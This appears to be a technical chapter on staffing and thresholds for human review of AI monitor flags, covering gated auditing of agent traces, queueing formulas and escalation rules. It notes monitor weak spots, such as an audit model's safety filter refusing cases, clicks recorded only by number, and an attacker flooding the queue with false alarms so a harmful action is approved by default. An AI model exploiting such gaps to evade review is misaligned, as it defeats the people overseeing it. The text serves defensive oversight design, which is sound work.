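Combining rules with a language model adds a different mechanism and saves a lot of money. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put automatic rules in front of an audit model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rules check the agent's next action and its earlier steps for combinations such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. Only the actions they select go to the audit model. The researchers tested this on recordings of 149 agent runs on workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

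| | Every action audited | Gated audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens (units of text processed) per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The gate cut the number of tokens by 69% and halved the false alarms, but recall fell by nearly nine percentage points. These rates are for whole runs, and a run counts as detected after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. The full audit caught 66 unsafe runs and the gated version caught 59. Ten of the 66 were missed by the gated version, so it must have caught three that the full audit missed.

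In five of the ten losses, the gate skipped the action that had triggered detection. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the recordings identified only by number, so the rules could not determine what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the audit model examined the relevant actions but returned milder verdicts or too few suspicious ones. Multiplying the audit model's recall in the full audit by the share of harmful actions that pass the gate would miss this second kind of loss.

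The study also uncovered a shared cause of failure that has little to do with judgement. The provider's safety filter refused 15 of the 347 audit requests in the gated version, mostly because the recordings contained harmful material. In one case, removing the single word "silently" from the agent's task was enough to stop the refusal, whereas rewriting the audit instructions was not. Zhang and colleagues treated every refusal as a flag. Of the gated version's 59 detections, 14 rest on a refusal alone, and without them its recall would be somewhere between 55.6% and 72.8%. (It is a range because the audit of a run stopped at the refusal, and later actions might have triggered detection anyway.)

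Two stages that use models from the same provider could hit the same filter on the same cases. If the pipeline treats a refusal as approval, both stages miss those cases, which are mainly harmful, since 14 of the 15 runs with refusals in the gated test were unsafe. If it treats a refusal as a flag, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, both stages pass those cases on, which adds to the human workload. Either way, a model of the pipeline should separate refusals from each stage's ordinary errors and measure their rates separately for harmful and harmless cases.

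## How long cases wait for human review

The monitors in the example send people 267 cases a day, which take about 67 hours to read. Three reviewers on duty around the clock supply 72 hours a day, which is enough on average. But cases arrive irregularly, and reviewers who are idle at 10:00 can't use that time on a case that arrives at 11:00. Some cases therefore have to wait, and the wait grows very quickly as the reviewers' spare time runs out.

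### Utilisation and Little's law

Let $\lambda$ be the number of cases that reach the review queue per hour and $\mu$ the number that one reviewer finishes per hour. In the example, $\lambda = 267/24 = 11.1$ and, at 15 minutes a case, $\mu = 4$. The ratio $R = \lambda/\mu = 2.78$ is the offered load, the hours of review work that arrive per hour. With $N$ reviewers on duty, utilisation is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{N\mu} = \frac{R}{N}.$$

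Utilisation is 93% with three reviewers and 70% with four. Two reviewers would receive 39% more work than they could do, so their backlog would grow for as long as traffic stayed at that level.

Little's law connects the backlog to the wait. If $L$ is the average number of cases waiting and $W$ the average time each one waits, then

$$L = \lambda W.$$

Little's law holds for long-run averages in any stable queue, whatever the order of review and however irregular the arrivals or review times. An operator can therefore estimate the mean wait without timing individual cases, by counting the backlog at regular intervals and dividing the average count by the arrival rate. If an average of 11 cases are waiting and 11.1 arrive per hour, the mean wait is about an hour.

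### The Erlang C formula

Little's law needs either the backlog or the wait as an input. To predict both from staffing, most call centres use a formula named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe it as the simplest and most widely used model in the business. It gives the probability that an arriving case finds every reviewer busy:

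$$C = \frac{\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{R^n}{n!} + \frac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

The derivation tracks $n$, the number of cases that are waiting or under review. New cases raise $n$ at rate $\lambda$, and decisions lower it at rate $n\mu$, or $N\mu$ once all $N$ reviewers are busy. In the long run, moves from $n-1$ to $n$ must be as frequent as moves back. The probability of having $n$ cases is therefore proportional to $R^n/n!$ up to $n = N$, and each further case multiplies it by $\rho$. The numerator sums these terms over the states in which no reviewer is free, and the denominator sums them over all states.

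A case that has to wait is in a queue that shrinks, on balance, at the rate of the reviewers' spare capacity, $N\mu - \lambda$. As the derivation in *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) shows, the mean wait and the chance of waiting longer than a time $t$ are

$$W = \frac{C}{N\mu - \lambda}, \qquad P(\text{wait} > t) = C\,e^{-(N\mu-\lambda)t}.$$

These results require five assumptions:

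- Cases arrive one by one, independently of each other (a Poisson process).
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are fairly short and a few are long.
- The average rates of arrival and review stay constant long enough for the queue to settle.
- Reviewers are interchangeable, and whoever is free takes the case that has waited longest.
- Every case stays in the queue until someone reviews it, and no case comes back.

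For three reviewers, $R^3/3!$ is 3.59, and dividing by $1-\rho = 0.073$ gives 49.3. The sum in the denominator is 7.65, which brings the whole denominator to 57.0, so $C = 49.3/57.0 = 87\%$. Dividing $C$ by the spare capacity of $12 - 11.13 = 0.87$ cases an hour gives a mean wait of almost exactly one hour.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Cases that wait at all | Mean wait | Wait over an hour | Mean backlog |
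|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 60 minutes | 36% | 11 cases |
| 4 | 70% | 42% | 5 minutes | 0.3% | 1 case |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 1 minute | under 0.01% | 0.2 cases |

Turnaround time, which includes the review itself, averages 75 minutes with three reviewers and 20 with four. Adding the fourth reviewer makes the team a third larger and cuts waiting time by more than 90%. A manager looking only at utilisation could easily conclude that a team of four was overstaffed.

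With three reviewers, a small error in the inputs can also make the wait much longer. They can handle 288 cases a day, only 21 more than they receive in the example. If the second monitor's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 5.2%, the mean wait would double to two hours. At 5.3% it would be almost four hours, and above about 5.4% the reviewers could never catch up. Few operators know a false-positive rate to within 0.4 percentage points, and a model update could easily change it by more than that.

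The formula has some support from call-centre data. Gans and colleagues report the average wait and utilisation for each of 3,867 hours at a small call centre in 1999. Waits vary widely from hour to hour, but on average they rise steeply at high utilisation, much as the formula predicts. Phone calls last minutes and callers hang up, so this is only indirect evidence about a queue of flagged AI outputs.

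### Why large teams can run closer to full

The wait depends on the number of reviewers as well as their utilisation. A service with ten times the traffic and 30 reviewers on duty would also have a utilisation of 93%, but its mean wait would be about 4 minutes instead of 60. Someone would finish a case roughly every half a minute, and random highs and lows in the arrivals would largely cancel out. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) tabulates a larger case, with an offered load of 1,000 and 1,029 servers, where utilisation is 97% and only 26% of arrivals wait at all.

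A rule of thumb captures the effect. Staffing should exceed the offered load by a multiple of its square root,

$$N = R + \beta\sqrt{R},$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good the service should be. According to Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, Erlang described the rule in 1924 and reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used it since 1913. Four reviewers in the example correspond to $\beta = 0.73$. At ten times the traffic, the same $\beta$ gives 32 reviewers instead of 40.

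The saving disappears if the team divides its queue. If each of the four reviewers handled only their own quarter of the cases, the mean wait would rise from 5 minutes to 34, because one reviewer could be idle while another had several cases waiting. With two pairs, each sharing a queue, the mean wait would be 14 minutes. Specialist reviewers may be worth this delay, but a model with interchangeable reviewers will omit it.

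The formula gives the number of people who must be at work at one time, so the payroll has to be larger. Three posts staffed around the clock require 504 hours of work a week, which takes 13 employees on 40-hour weeks, and four posts take 17. These numbers don't allow for holidays, illness or breaks. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn recommend scheduling 105 or 110 people for every 100 a shift needs.

### Irregular arrivals and review times

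Real review times are unlikely to be exponential. In the call-centre data that Mandelbaum and Zeltyn discuss, arrivals were essentially Poisson but service times were close to lognormal, a distribution that can have many short values and a long tail. Review times for AI outputs probably have a long tail too, because a reviewer can dismiss an obvious false alarm in a minute but may need hours to reconstruct what an agent did over a long session.

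Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, studied a single server with utilisation just below 1. He proved that under certain conditions the waiting time, multiplied by $1-\rho$, approaches an exponential distribution, whatever the exact shape of the arrivals and service times. The approximation known as Kingman's formula, which he had published the year before, gives the mean:

$$W \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}\cdot\tau.$$

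Here $\tau$ is the mean service time, $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for service times. Both ratios are 1 in the Erlang model. The first factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

The formula is for one server, but three busy reviewers behave rather like one reviewer who is three times as fast. With $\tau$ set to 5 minutes, the formula gives a wait of 64 minutes, close to the 60 minutes from Erlang C. For four reviewers it gives 8.6 minutes instead of 5.2, because the approximation is good only near full capacity. For a team, multiplying the mean wait from Erlang C by $(c_a^2 + c_s^2)/2$ works better.

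Suppose 95% of reviews take 10 minutes and the other 5% take 110. The average is still 15 minutes and utilisation hasn't changed, but $c_s^2$ is 2.1 and the mean wait for three reviewers rises from 60 minutes to about 93. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the mean wait would be about 30 minutes. An operator who records only the average review time can't distinguish these cases. Moving the long investigations to a separate team may shorten the wait for other cases, provided that team doesn't draw on the same three reviewers.

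### Cases that arrive together

Flags are often related, so cases can arrive in groups. An agent may repeat a forbidden command in a loop, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) may spread among users, or a new model version may phrase harmless answers in a way that sets off a monitor. If the example's 267 daily cases arrived in groups of ten, the mean wait would be about six hours with three reviewers and 55 minutes with four.

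A single large burst is easier to work out. Suppose 200 flags arrive at once. Reviewers still have to deal with the normal traffic, so only their spare capacity reduces the pile:

$$\text{time to clear} = \frac{200}{N\mu - \lambda}.$$

Three reviewers need about 229 hours, or nine and a half days, to clear the backlog from the burst, and four need about 41 hours. If cases are reviewed in the order they arrive, the first case after the burst waits about 17 hours with three reviewers and 12.5 with four, a modest difference. The fourth reviewer helps later cases more, because about 2,550 ordinary cases arrive before three reviewers clear the backlog, compared with about 460 for four.

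Longer surges can cause much longer waits. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. It adds that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. If the example's flags rose by the same factor for 30 days, four reviewers would end the month with a backlog of about 10,100 cases and would need almost three more months of normal traffic to clear it.

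Grouping related flags before they enter the queue can save reviewers a lot of time. If the 200 flags come from one agent in one session, a reviewer might judge them together in an hour, whereas 200 separate reviews would take 50 hours. But grouping flags too freely could hide a harmful action among 199 harmless ones, so the operator should test the grouping like any other stage.

### Daily cycles and office hours

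Traffic usually follows the working day. Call centres deal with this by applying Erlang C to each half-hour separately, which works only if the queue settles quickly within each interval. A busy review team's queue settles more slowly. In the example, the queue takes two to three days to return to its usual behaviour after a disturbance with three reviewers, but only a few hours with four. The one-hour mean wait is therefore an average over weeks, and waits on any given day can be very different.

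Suppose that cases arrive at one and a half times the average rate for 12 hours and at half the average rate for the other 12. The daily total is still 267, but by the end of the busy period, three reviewers have a backlog of about 56 cases, and a new case waits nearly five hours. If one of the three moves from the night shift to the day shift, that wait falls to about half an hour with no extra staff hours. (Both figures leave out the random fluctuations, which add to the wait.)

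Office hours create waits that extra staff can't remove. A case flagged at 18:00 on Friday waits 63 hours if the office reopens at 09:00 on Monday. If a team works from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, its mean wait is at least 14.5 hours however many reviewers it has, because that is the average time until the office is next open. This average includes cases that arrive during office hours, for which that time is zero.

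If traffic stayed constant through the weekend, about 700 cases would be waiting on Monday morning. The week's work requires at least 11 reviewers throughout office hours, and they wouldn't empty the queue until Friday afternoon. By Little's law, the average wait would be about 28 hours. Those 11 reviewers work 495 hours a week, while keeping three on duty around the clock takes 504 hours and gives a mean wait of one hour. A small team on call at night and at weekends can therefore reduce waiting times more than several extra people in the office.

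### When work exceeds capacity

When more cases arrive each hour than reviewers can handle, the backlog grows by the difference. As the previous section showed, even a slight correlation between the monitors' false alarms could send reviewers 517 cases a day. Three reviewers would then fall behind by 229 cases a day, and after a week a new case would wait five and a half days.

Repeat attempts can overload a team too. An agent may respond to a denial by trying a similar action that also needs review, and Erlang C doesn't account for these returning cases. If more than about 7% of decisions led to another case, three reviewers could no longer keep up.

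Hiring and training more reviewers takes time, and *Flow-by-Flow* shows that extra capacity does not delay overload for long if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. At growth of 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. In the example, the same growth would overload three reviewers in three and a half months and four in about 17 months.

The operator can also slow the AI system. Waits are so sensitive to load near full capacity that 10% fewer outputs would cut the mean wait with three reviewers from 60 minutes to 21. Raising the monitors' thresholds as the backlog grows also reduces arrivals, but it lets more harmful cases through unreviewed.

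Blocking review can slow the system automatically, because an agent produces no new cases while it waits for a decision. Suppose the example's outputs come from 200 agents, each of which normally sends people a case about every 18 hours of running time. If a faulty monitor doubles that rate, the backlog grows only until about 108 agents are running and 92 are waiting, with a turnaround of nearly eight hours. Users would probably notice the lost work sooner than a growing list of unread cases. Under after-the-fact review, the agents keep running unless the operator adds a rule to stop them.

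### Letting cases expire

Some cases leave the queue unreviewed. A user may cancel the task, or the operator may set a time limit after which the system applies a default. *Designing a call center with impatient customers* (2002) criticises the common call-centre models for leaving out callers who hang up, and analyses the simplest model that includes them. That model, now known as Erlang-A (A for abandonment), adds to Erlang C the single assumption that each waiting case has its own random time limit, exponentially distributed with mean $1/\theta$.

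Waiting cases then expire at a total rate of $\theta L$. In the long run this must equal $\lambda$ times the share that expires, and by Little's law $L = \lambda W$, so

$$\text{share expired} = \theta W.$$

Such a queue is always stable, because more cases expire as the backlog grows. In the example with three reviewers and an average limit of 24 hours, about six cases a day would expire, and the mean wait would drop from an hour to just over half an hour. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn explain that so few departures can shorten the wait this much because they happen when the queue is long, which is when removing work helps most. In their example of a call centre with 50 agents, the average wait falls from 20.8 seconds to 3.7 when 3.1% of callers hang up, but would fall only to 8.8 seconds if the same share of calls were removed at random.

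A team that reports the wait only for reviewed cases can shorten the reported wait by letting old cases expire, so a shorter wait may only mean that nobody looked at the cases that would have waited longest. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn note that the best policy under this measure is to serve the newest arrival first. The operator should therefore report the share of expired cases alongside the wait.

Under heavy overload, the share of cases that expire before review depends almost entirely on capacity. With 517 cases a day and capacity to review 288, about 44% expire whether the limit is an hour or a week. A longer limit only makes the cases that do get reviewed wait longer. If every case has the same fixed limit and reviewers take the oldest first, nearly every case they reach has already waited almost the full limit.

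The default then decides what happens to those 229 cases. The following figures assume that harmful and harmless cases are equally likely to expire.

| Default when a case expires | Harmful outputs stopped per day | Recall of the pipeline | Harmless outputs blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 7.6 | 38% | 0 |
| Block | 15.2 | 76% | about 221 |

With enough reviewers, the pipeline's recall was 68.4%. Blocking unreviewed cases by default gives higher recall because it stops all the harmful ones, while human reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful cases they read. But it also blocks about 29 harmless outputs for every extra harmful one that reviewers didn't reach. That may be acceptable for an agent about to delete a production database, but it may well not be for a chatbot answering medical questions. Under after-the-fact review, the action has already happened, so the only defaults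 left are closing the case or taking a precaution, such as suspending the account.

Allowing actions by default when the time limit for review expires also lets an attacker fill the queue with false alarms and wait for a harmful action to be approved without any human seeing it. If the system blocks by default instead, the same false alarms can cause an outage for ordinary users.

### Capacity caps and reviewer-load limits

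Two proposals from August 2026 would set the limit in advance. *Flow-by-Flow*, by Hiroki Naito, suggests a cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week for a group of patent examiners. The institution would set the cap from its own records, below the workload at which reviewers' error rates begin to rise. Work that isn't finished when the time runs out carries over to the next period:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K),$$

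where $Q_t$ is the backlog in hours of review work, $A_t$ is the newly admitted work and $K$ is the cap.

Review time never exceeds $K$ by construction, but if admitted work exceeds $K$ on average, the backlog and the delay grow without limit. With a cap of 72 hours a day, the 517 daily cases above, which need 129 hours of review, would add 57 hours to the backlog every day. A cap on review time protects the quality of each review, but the institution also has to limit how much work enters the queue.

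Naito considers several ways to limit admissions to a review queue, including a quota for each submitter, a lottery, and a waiting period that a verified person has to sit through for every large submission. These suit patent offices, courts and journals, where a rejected applicant can come back later. In a monitoring pipeline, the monitor has already flagged the case, and refusing to admit it means allowing or blocking the action without review. A cap on admissions therefore needs a default decision, just as expiry does, but the cap applies it immediately instead of after a day in the queue.

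No institution has implemented the full design. Naito tested it only in a simulation of 100,000 combinations of assumed values, which tracked yearly workload and capacity but not queue dynamics. The design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. This advantage disappeared in most combinations if submitters learned within about six years to get around the score that estimates how much work a submission will create. Even with the full design, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median case. The simulation supports the idea that limits on growth outlast one-off increases in capacity, but provides no evidence about waiting times in an AI review queue.

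*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, is closer to AI monitoring. It proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk tier and time period. The operator would track approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. If the load passed the limit, the operator would have to reduce it, for example by pausing low-priority agents. The proposal includes no figure for the maximum load and no trial results.

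The two limits would work best at different levels of utilisation. In the example, a reviewer can finish an average of 32 cases in an eight-hour shift. If the per-reviewer maximum were also 32, three reviewers would stay below it while cases waited an hour on average. A maximum of 22 or 23 would require a fourth reviewer at the example's normal traffic and cut the mean wait to about 5 minutes. An operator who wants short waits therefore has to set the maximum well below what a reviewer can finish in a shift.

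## Where to set the thresholds

An operator can change a monitor's threshold in a minute, while hiring a reviewer takes weeks. Each threshold has its own recall and false-positive rate, and the operator has to choose among these pairs. The example so far has used only one pair for each monitor.

### What one monitor can trade

Take the second monitor, which receives 19 harmful and 4,999 harmless cases a day. Suppose its scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless cases and on $d$ for harmful ones. The monitor's 90% recall at 5% false positives then implies $d = 2.93$, which fixes the rest of the curve:

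| False-positive rate | Recall | Cases reaching people per day | Harmful cases people catch per day | Chance of harm exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.1% | 1,018 | 14.9 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 518 | 14.4 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 267 | 13.7 | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 83.3% | 141 | 12.7 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 72.6% | 64 | 11.0 | 4.5% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to move a threshold. At the 5% setting, 6.4% of the cases people read are harmful, but a case that only just reaches the threshold has a 0.64% chance of being harmful, because most harmful cases score well above it. If an operator lowered the threshold slightly, people would have to review about 155 extra cases to find one more harmful one, though an operator who relied on precision might expect it to take only 16.

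The chance of harm at a given score depends on the likelihood ratio,

$$L(x) = \frac{p(x \mid H)}{p(x \mid \bar H)},$$

which compares how often harmful and harmless cases produce the evidence $x$. It multiplies the odds of harm, just as $r/f$ did for a flag. At the 5% setting $L$ is 1.7 at the threshold, and it rises with the score, so a cutoff on the score is also a cutoff on $L$.

For some monitors, a higher score doesn't mean an attack is more likely. Suppose a monitor counts suspicious commands in a session. Three might mean an attack, but three hundred almost always mean that someone is running an authorised security test. If the threshold were a cutoff on the count, security tests would use up much of the false-positive allowance.

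According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as stated in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), no test with the same or a lower false-positive rate can miss fewer cases than a cutoff on $L$. Suppose a rule flags a group of cases with $L = 2$ and ignores another group with $L = 10$, and each group contains 1% of all harmless cases. The flagged group then contains 2% of the harmful cases and the ignored group 10%. Flagging the second group instead of the first leaves the false-positive rate unchanged and raises recall by eight percentage points. Only a rule that flags everything above some value of $L$ and nothing below it cannot be improved by such a swap.

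*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the lemma in the other direction, to monitors that block agents' actions. For a given limit on the miss rate, a likelihood-ratio cutoff produces the fewest false blocks. When a monitor gives whole-number scores, the cutoff may need some randomness. If scores of 7 or more flag 3% of harmless cases and scores of 6 or more flag 8%, an operator who can accept flagging 5% should flag everything from 7 up and a random two-fifths of the 6s.

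The same analysis shows that extra information can never worsen the best achievable trade-off. But a real monitor may use the information badly, as Anthropic's classifier did when it also received the agent's messages. The limit on the miss rate also has to suit the unit being judged. If a monitor independently misses 10% of harmful actions, at least one of five harmful actions gets through 41% of the time.

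### Doubt and expected harm

Many systems escalate the cases that the monitor is unsure about. The idea comes from research on classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow's rule, from 1970, passes a case on when the classifier's chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty assigned to passing it on. That chance is a measure of doubt, which can differ greatly from expected harm. In the following made-up example, an agent proposes three actions and a person has time to review one.

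| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Chance that the monitor's best guess is wrong | Expected loss if the action runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename files in a test folder | 50% | €20 | 50% | €10 |
| Delete an old database backup | 2% | €100,000 | 2% | €2,000 |
| Send customer records to an unknown address | 97% | €100,000 | 3% | €97,000 |

An operator who escalates by doubt sends the file-renaming case to the reviewer and leaves the other two to the monitor, while one who escalates by expected loss sends the reviewer the customer-records case.

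Which operator is right depends on what happens to cases that nobody reviews. If the monitor blocks whatever it rates as probably harmful, it will stop the customer records from being sent, even without a reviewer. The backup is still a problem, because the monitor will allow it. If unreviewed actions run, as in the example pipeline, escalating by doubt lets the records go to a stranger.

Even when a monitor can block, doubt is the right measure only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let a harmful action cost $D$ if it runs and a harmless one cost $B$ if the monitor blocks it. Allowing a case with probability of harm $p$ has an expected cost of $pD$, and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. The two are equal at

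$$p = \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

With $D$ at €100,000 and $B$ at €100, blocking and allowing an action have the same expected cost when the probability that it is harmful is about 0.1%. A perfect reviewer adds the most value at that point, because the monitor's cheaper option has a lower expected cost on either side of it. A monitor that escalates its 50:50 cases would use reviewers' time on actions it should simply have blocked.

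Escalating an uncertain case also helps only if the reviewer can resolve the uncertainty. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) simulated two stages that each measured a different property of the case. Passing on the cases closest to the first stage's decision boundary gave a much higher error rate than the best rule, because the second stage's measurement didn't necessarily help with those cases. Similarly, a human reviewer who sees only that an agent clicked on item 47 may not have enough information to judge the action.

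*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor that scores risk, uncertainty and potential impact separately, each from 0 to 1, whenever text is about to enter an agent's memory, change its permissions or reach a tool. Ambiguous or high-impact cases go to a larger model, and some end up with the user. In a test of 88 attacks, 12.5% succeeded, compared with 14.7% for the best rival defence, a difference of about two attacks. People had to intervene in 33% of cases instead of 69%. The test doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed to these results.

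### The rule for a fixed review budget

Suppose case $i$ is harmful with probability $p_i$ and would then cause a loss of $D_i$ if nobody stopped it. Reviewers recognise a share $r_H$ of harmful cases, so a review avoids an expected loss of $p_i r_H D_i$. The review costs $c_i$ in wages and takes $t_i$ hours. The operator wants to use $K$ hours of review to avoid the most expected loss, net of wages.

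The solution is to rank cases by net benefit per hour and work down the list until the hours run out. If the last case that fits has a net benefit of $\kappa$ per hour, the operator should escalate case $i$ when

$$p_i\, r_H\, D_i \;\ge\; c_i + \kappa\, t_i.$$

The term $\kappa t_i$ is the shadow price of capacity, the benefit the reviewer would have produced by spending the same time on another case. It is zero if reviewers have spare time.

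In the example, suppose each harmful output that gets through costs €10,000 and each review costs €10. At the present threshold, a borderline case has a 0.64% chance of being harmful, so reviewing it avoids an expected loss of $0.0064 \times 0.8 \times 10{,}000$, or about €51. If the team can review only the 267 cases it now receives, the shadow price of one place is about €41. A two-hour investigation takes up eight places, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids an expected loss of at least about €411.

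The shadow price also shows whether hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile. Here, one more review would be worth €41 more than its wages. If the operator could buy any number of reviews at €10 each, the shadow price would be zero and the best threshold would fall until borderline cases had a 0.125% chance of harm. About 715 cases a day would then reach people. The calculation assumes that reviews are immediate, so it leaves out delays when reviewers have no spare time.

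When reviewers are scarce, they can also spend less time on each case. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking drafts written by AI. In this model, a higher congestion penalty raises the risk level at which review begins and shortens every review above that level. The penalty must equal the extra waiting that slightly more review would cause, and more than one value can meet this condition. The same workplace could therefore have a relaxed equilibrium, where reviewers check many drafts, and a crowded one, where they check few.

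### Two stages, one budget

When two monitors feed the same reviewers, their thresholds should be set together. Suppose the first monitor has the same kind of curve as the second, with $d = 3.29$ to match its 95% recall at 5% false positives. If the monitors err independently, lowering either one's false-positive rate from 5% to 4% cuts the harmless cases reaching people from 250 a day to 200. The effect on recall differs:

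| False-positive rates of monitors 1 and 2 | Harmless cases reaching people per day | Recall of both monitors together | Harmful cases people catch per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 250 | 85.5% | 13.68 |
| 4% and 5% | 200 | 84.4% | 13.51 |
| 5% and 4% | 200 | 83.6% | 13.38 |
| 3% and 8.3% | 250 | 86.4% | 13.83 |

For the same reduction in human work, tightening the first monitor loses 0.17 catches a day and tightening the second loses 0.30, so the operator should tighten the first. The last row shows the result of tightening the first monitor and loosening the second until no further exchange helps. This adds about 53 catches a year without any more human work, and the second monitor has 40% fewer cases to process.

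At that optimum, a 1% relative cut in either monitor's false-positive rate costs the same relative loss of recall. Since the slope of a monitor's curve at its threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, the condition is

$$\frac{f_1 L_1}{r_1} = \frac{f_2 L_2}{r_2}.$$

At the original settings the left side is 0.053 and the right side 0.095.

Trapeznikov and colleagues work backwards from the last stage to derive the general rule that each stage should pass a case on only if the expected loss from deciding now exceeds the cost of the next stage plus the expected costs of everything after it. In the example, a harmless case that the first monitor passes on has a 5% chance of taking a €51 place with a reviewer, an expected cost of about €2.57. A case at the monitor's threshold has only a 0.02% chance of harm, so passing it on avoids an expected loss of about €1.44. This is less than the reviewer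 cost, so the threshold is too low even if running the second monitor costs nothing.

Correlated errors change these figures. Tightening one monitor's threshold removes the harmless cases that scored lowest on that monitor. If the two monitors' scores are correlated, the other monitor would have dropped many of those cases anyway, so the reviewers' load would fall by less than a fifth. An operator who has both monitors' scores on the same labelled sample can count the outcome for every pair of thresholds instead of assuming independence.

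### Calibrated scores

The budget rule requires $p_i$ to be a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of all cases with a score of 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other value. Calibration isn't necessary when there is one monitor, all losses are equal and the number of reviews is fixed. The operator then only has to rank the cases correctly, so doubling every score wouldn't change which cases are reviewed.

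Calibration is necessary when losses differ or several monitors share reviewers. If a monitor for data leaks overstates the probability of harm tenfold and a monitor for destructive commands is accurate, leaks will get ten times too much weight. Reviewers will read harmless file transfers while more dangerous deletions go through unread. Comparing expected harm with the cost of a review will also be unreliable, because an estimate of €51 may really be €5.

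Scores can also lose their calibration when the share of harmful cases changes, even if the monitor stays the same. On a test set where half the cases are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In the example's raw traffic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 4,999, or a 0.18% chance of harm. Among cases the first monitor has already flagged, the chance is 3.3% if the monitors err independently. Treating 0.9 as the probability would overstate expected harm by a factor of 500 in raw traffic and 27 among flagged cases. The correction is to multiply the score's odds by the ratio of the odds of harm in live cases to those in the test set.

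Language models readily give numbers that look like probabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues state that their monitor's scores are judgements against a rubric, and their system can still use them with thresholds fixed in advance. But an operator can't multiply such a score by a loss in euros to get an expected loss. To convert the scores into probabilities, the operator can group labelled cases by score and replace each score with the share of cases in its group that were harmful. This takes far more harmful cases than a small sample of ordinary traffic contains.

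### Learning when to pass a case on

Developers can instead learn the escalation rule directly from examples. They usually train each classifier on all the data and then choose thresholds for its confidence scores, so the later classifiers learn from many cases that they will never receive in use. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train the classifiers and escalation rules together. At each stage, the rule uses all the information gathered so far to choose between deciding now and running the next stage.

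Each mistake costs one unit, and a case also adds the cost of every stage it went through. Such a loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a decision changes. The researchers replace it with a smoother one and prove that driving the replacement to its minimum also gives the best possible decisions under the original loss. (They call this property calibration too, but it has nothing to do with calibrated scores.)

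For a cascade, the proof assumes that the latest stage's information includes everything relevant from earlier stages. This assumption is separate from independence of errors, and it can fail in monitoring. If one check receives web pages and the next receives only the agent's commands, the earlier check may have relevant information that the later one lacks.

Two other features limit the direct use of this work in a pipeline with human reviewers. Each stage has a fixed, known cost, so escalating a case costs the same whether one case is waiting or a thousand. Every mistake also counts equally, which is a poor fit for rare harms. A monitor that approved every output in the example would be right 99.98% of the time, so the training loss would have to weight missed harm much more heavily than false alarms.

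### Thresholds that move with the backlog

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) accounts for the review queue in content moderation. It argues that fixed thresholds waste capacity because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. Its rule sends a post to human reviewers when the expected loss from relying on the AI outweighs the congestion the post would add. The system also learns from the reviewers' labels, so a long queue delays learning as well as decisions.

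In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out the form of the best moving threshold. When a case with score $s$ arrives, their controller observes the number $q$ of cases waiting or under review and the monitor's current reliability $g$, which switches at random between a normal state and worse ones. A case that doesn't go to a person has an expected error cost $c_{\text{auto}}(s,g)$, which rises with the score and as reliability gets worse. Sending the case to a person incurs a fee $c_h$, and every case in the system adds a cost for each unit of time it stays.

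Let $V(q,g)$ be the lowest expected total of future costs from a given state, with distant costs discounted. The controller should escalate when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,g) \;\ge\; c_h + \big[V(q+1,g) - V(q,g)\big].$$

The bracketed term is again the shadow price of capacity, but it now measures the future loss from adding one case to the queue, and it changes from minute to minute. Because the left side rises with the score, each combination of queue length and reliability has a single threshold, and an operator can calculate the whole table of thresholds in advance.

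A simple case shows the size of the price. Blok (2011), in *Markov decision processes with unbounded transition rates*, gives an exact value function for one server with a fixed arrival rate $\lambda$ and service rate $\mu$. If each case costs one unit per hour in the system, adding a case to a queue of $q$ costs

$$\frac{q+1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

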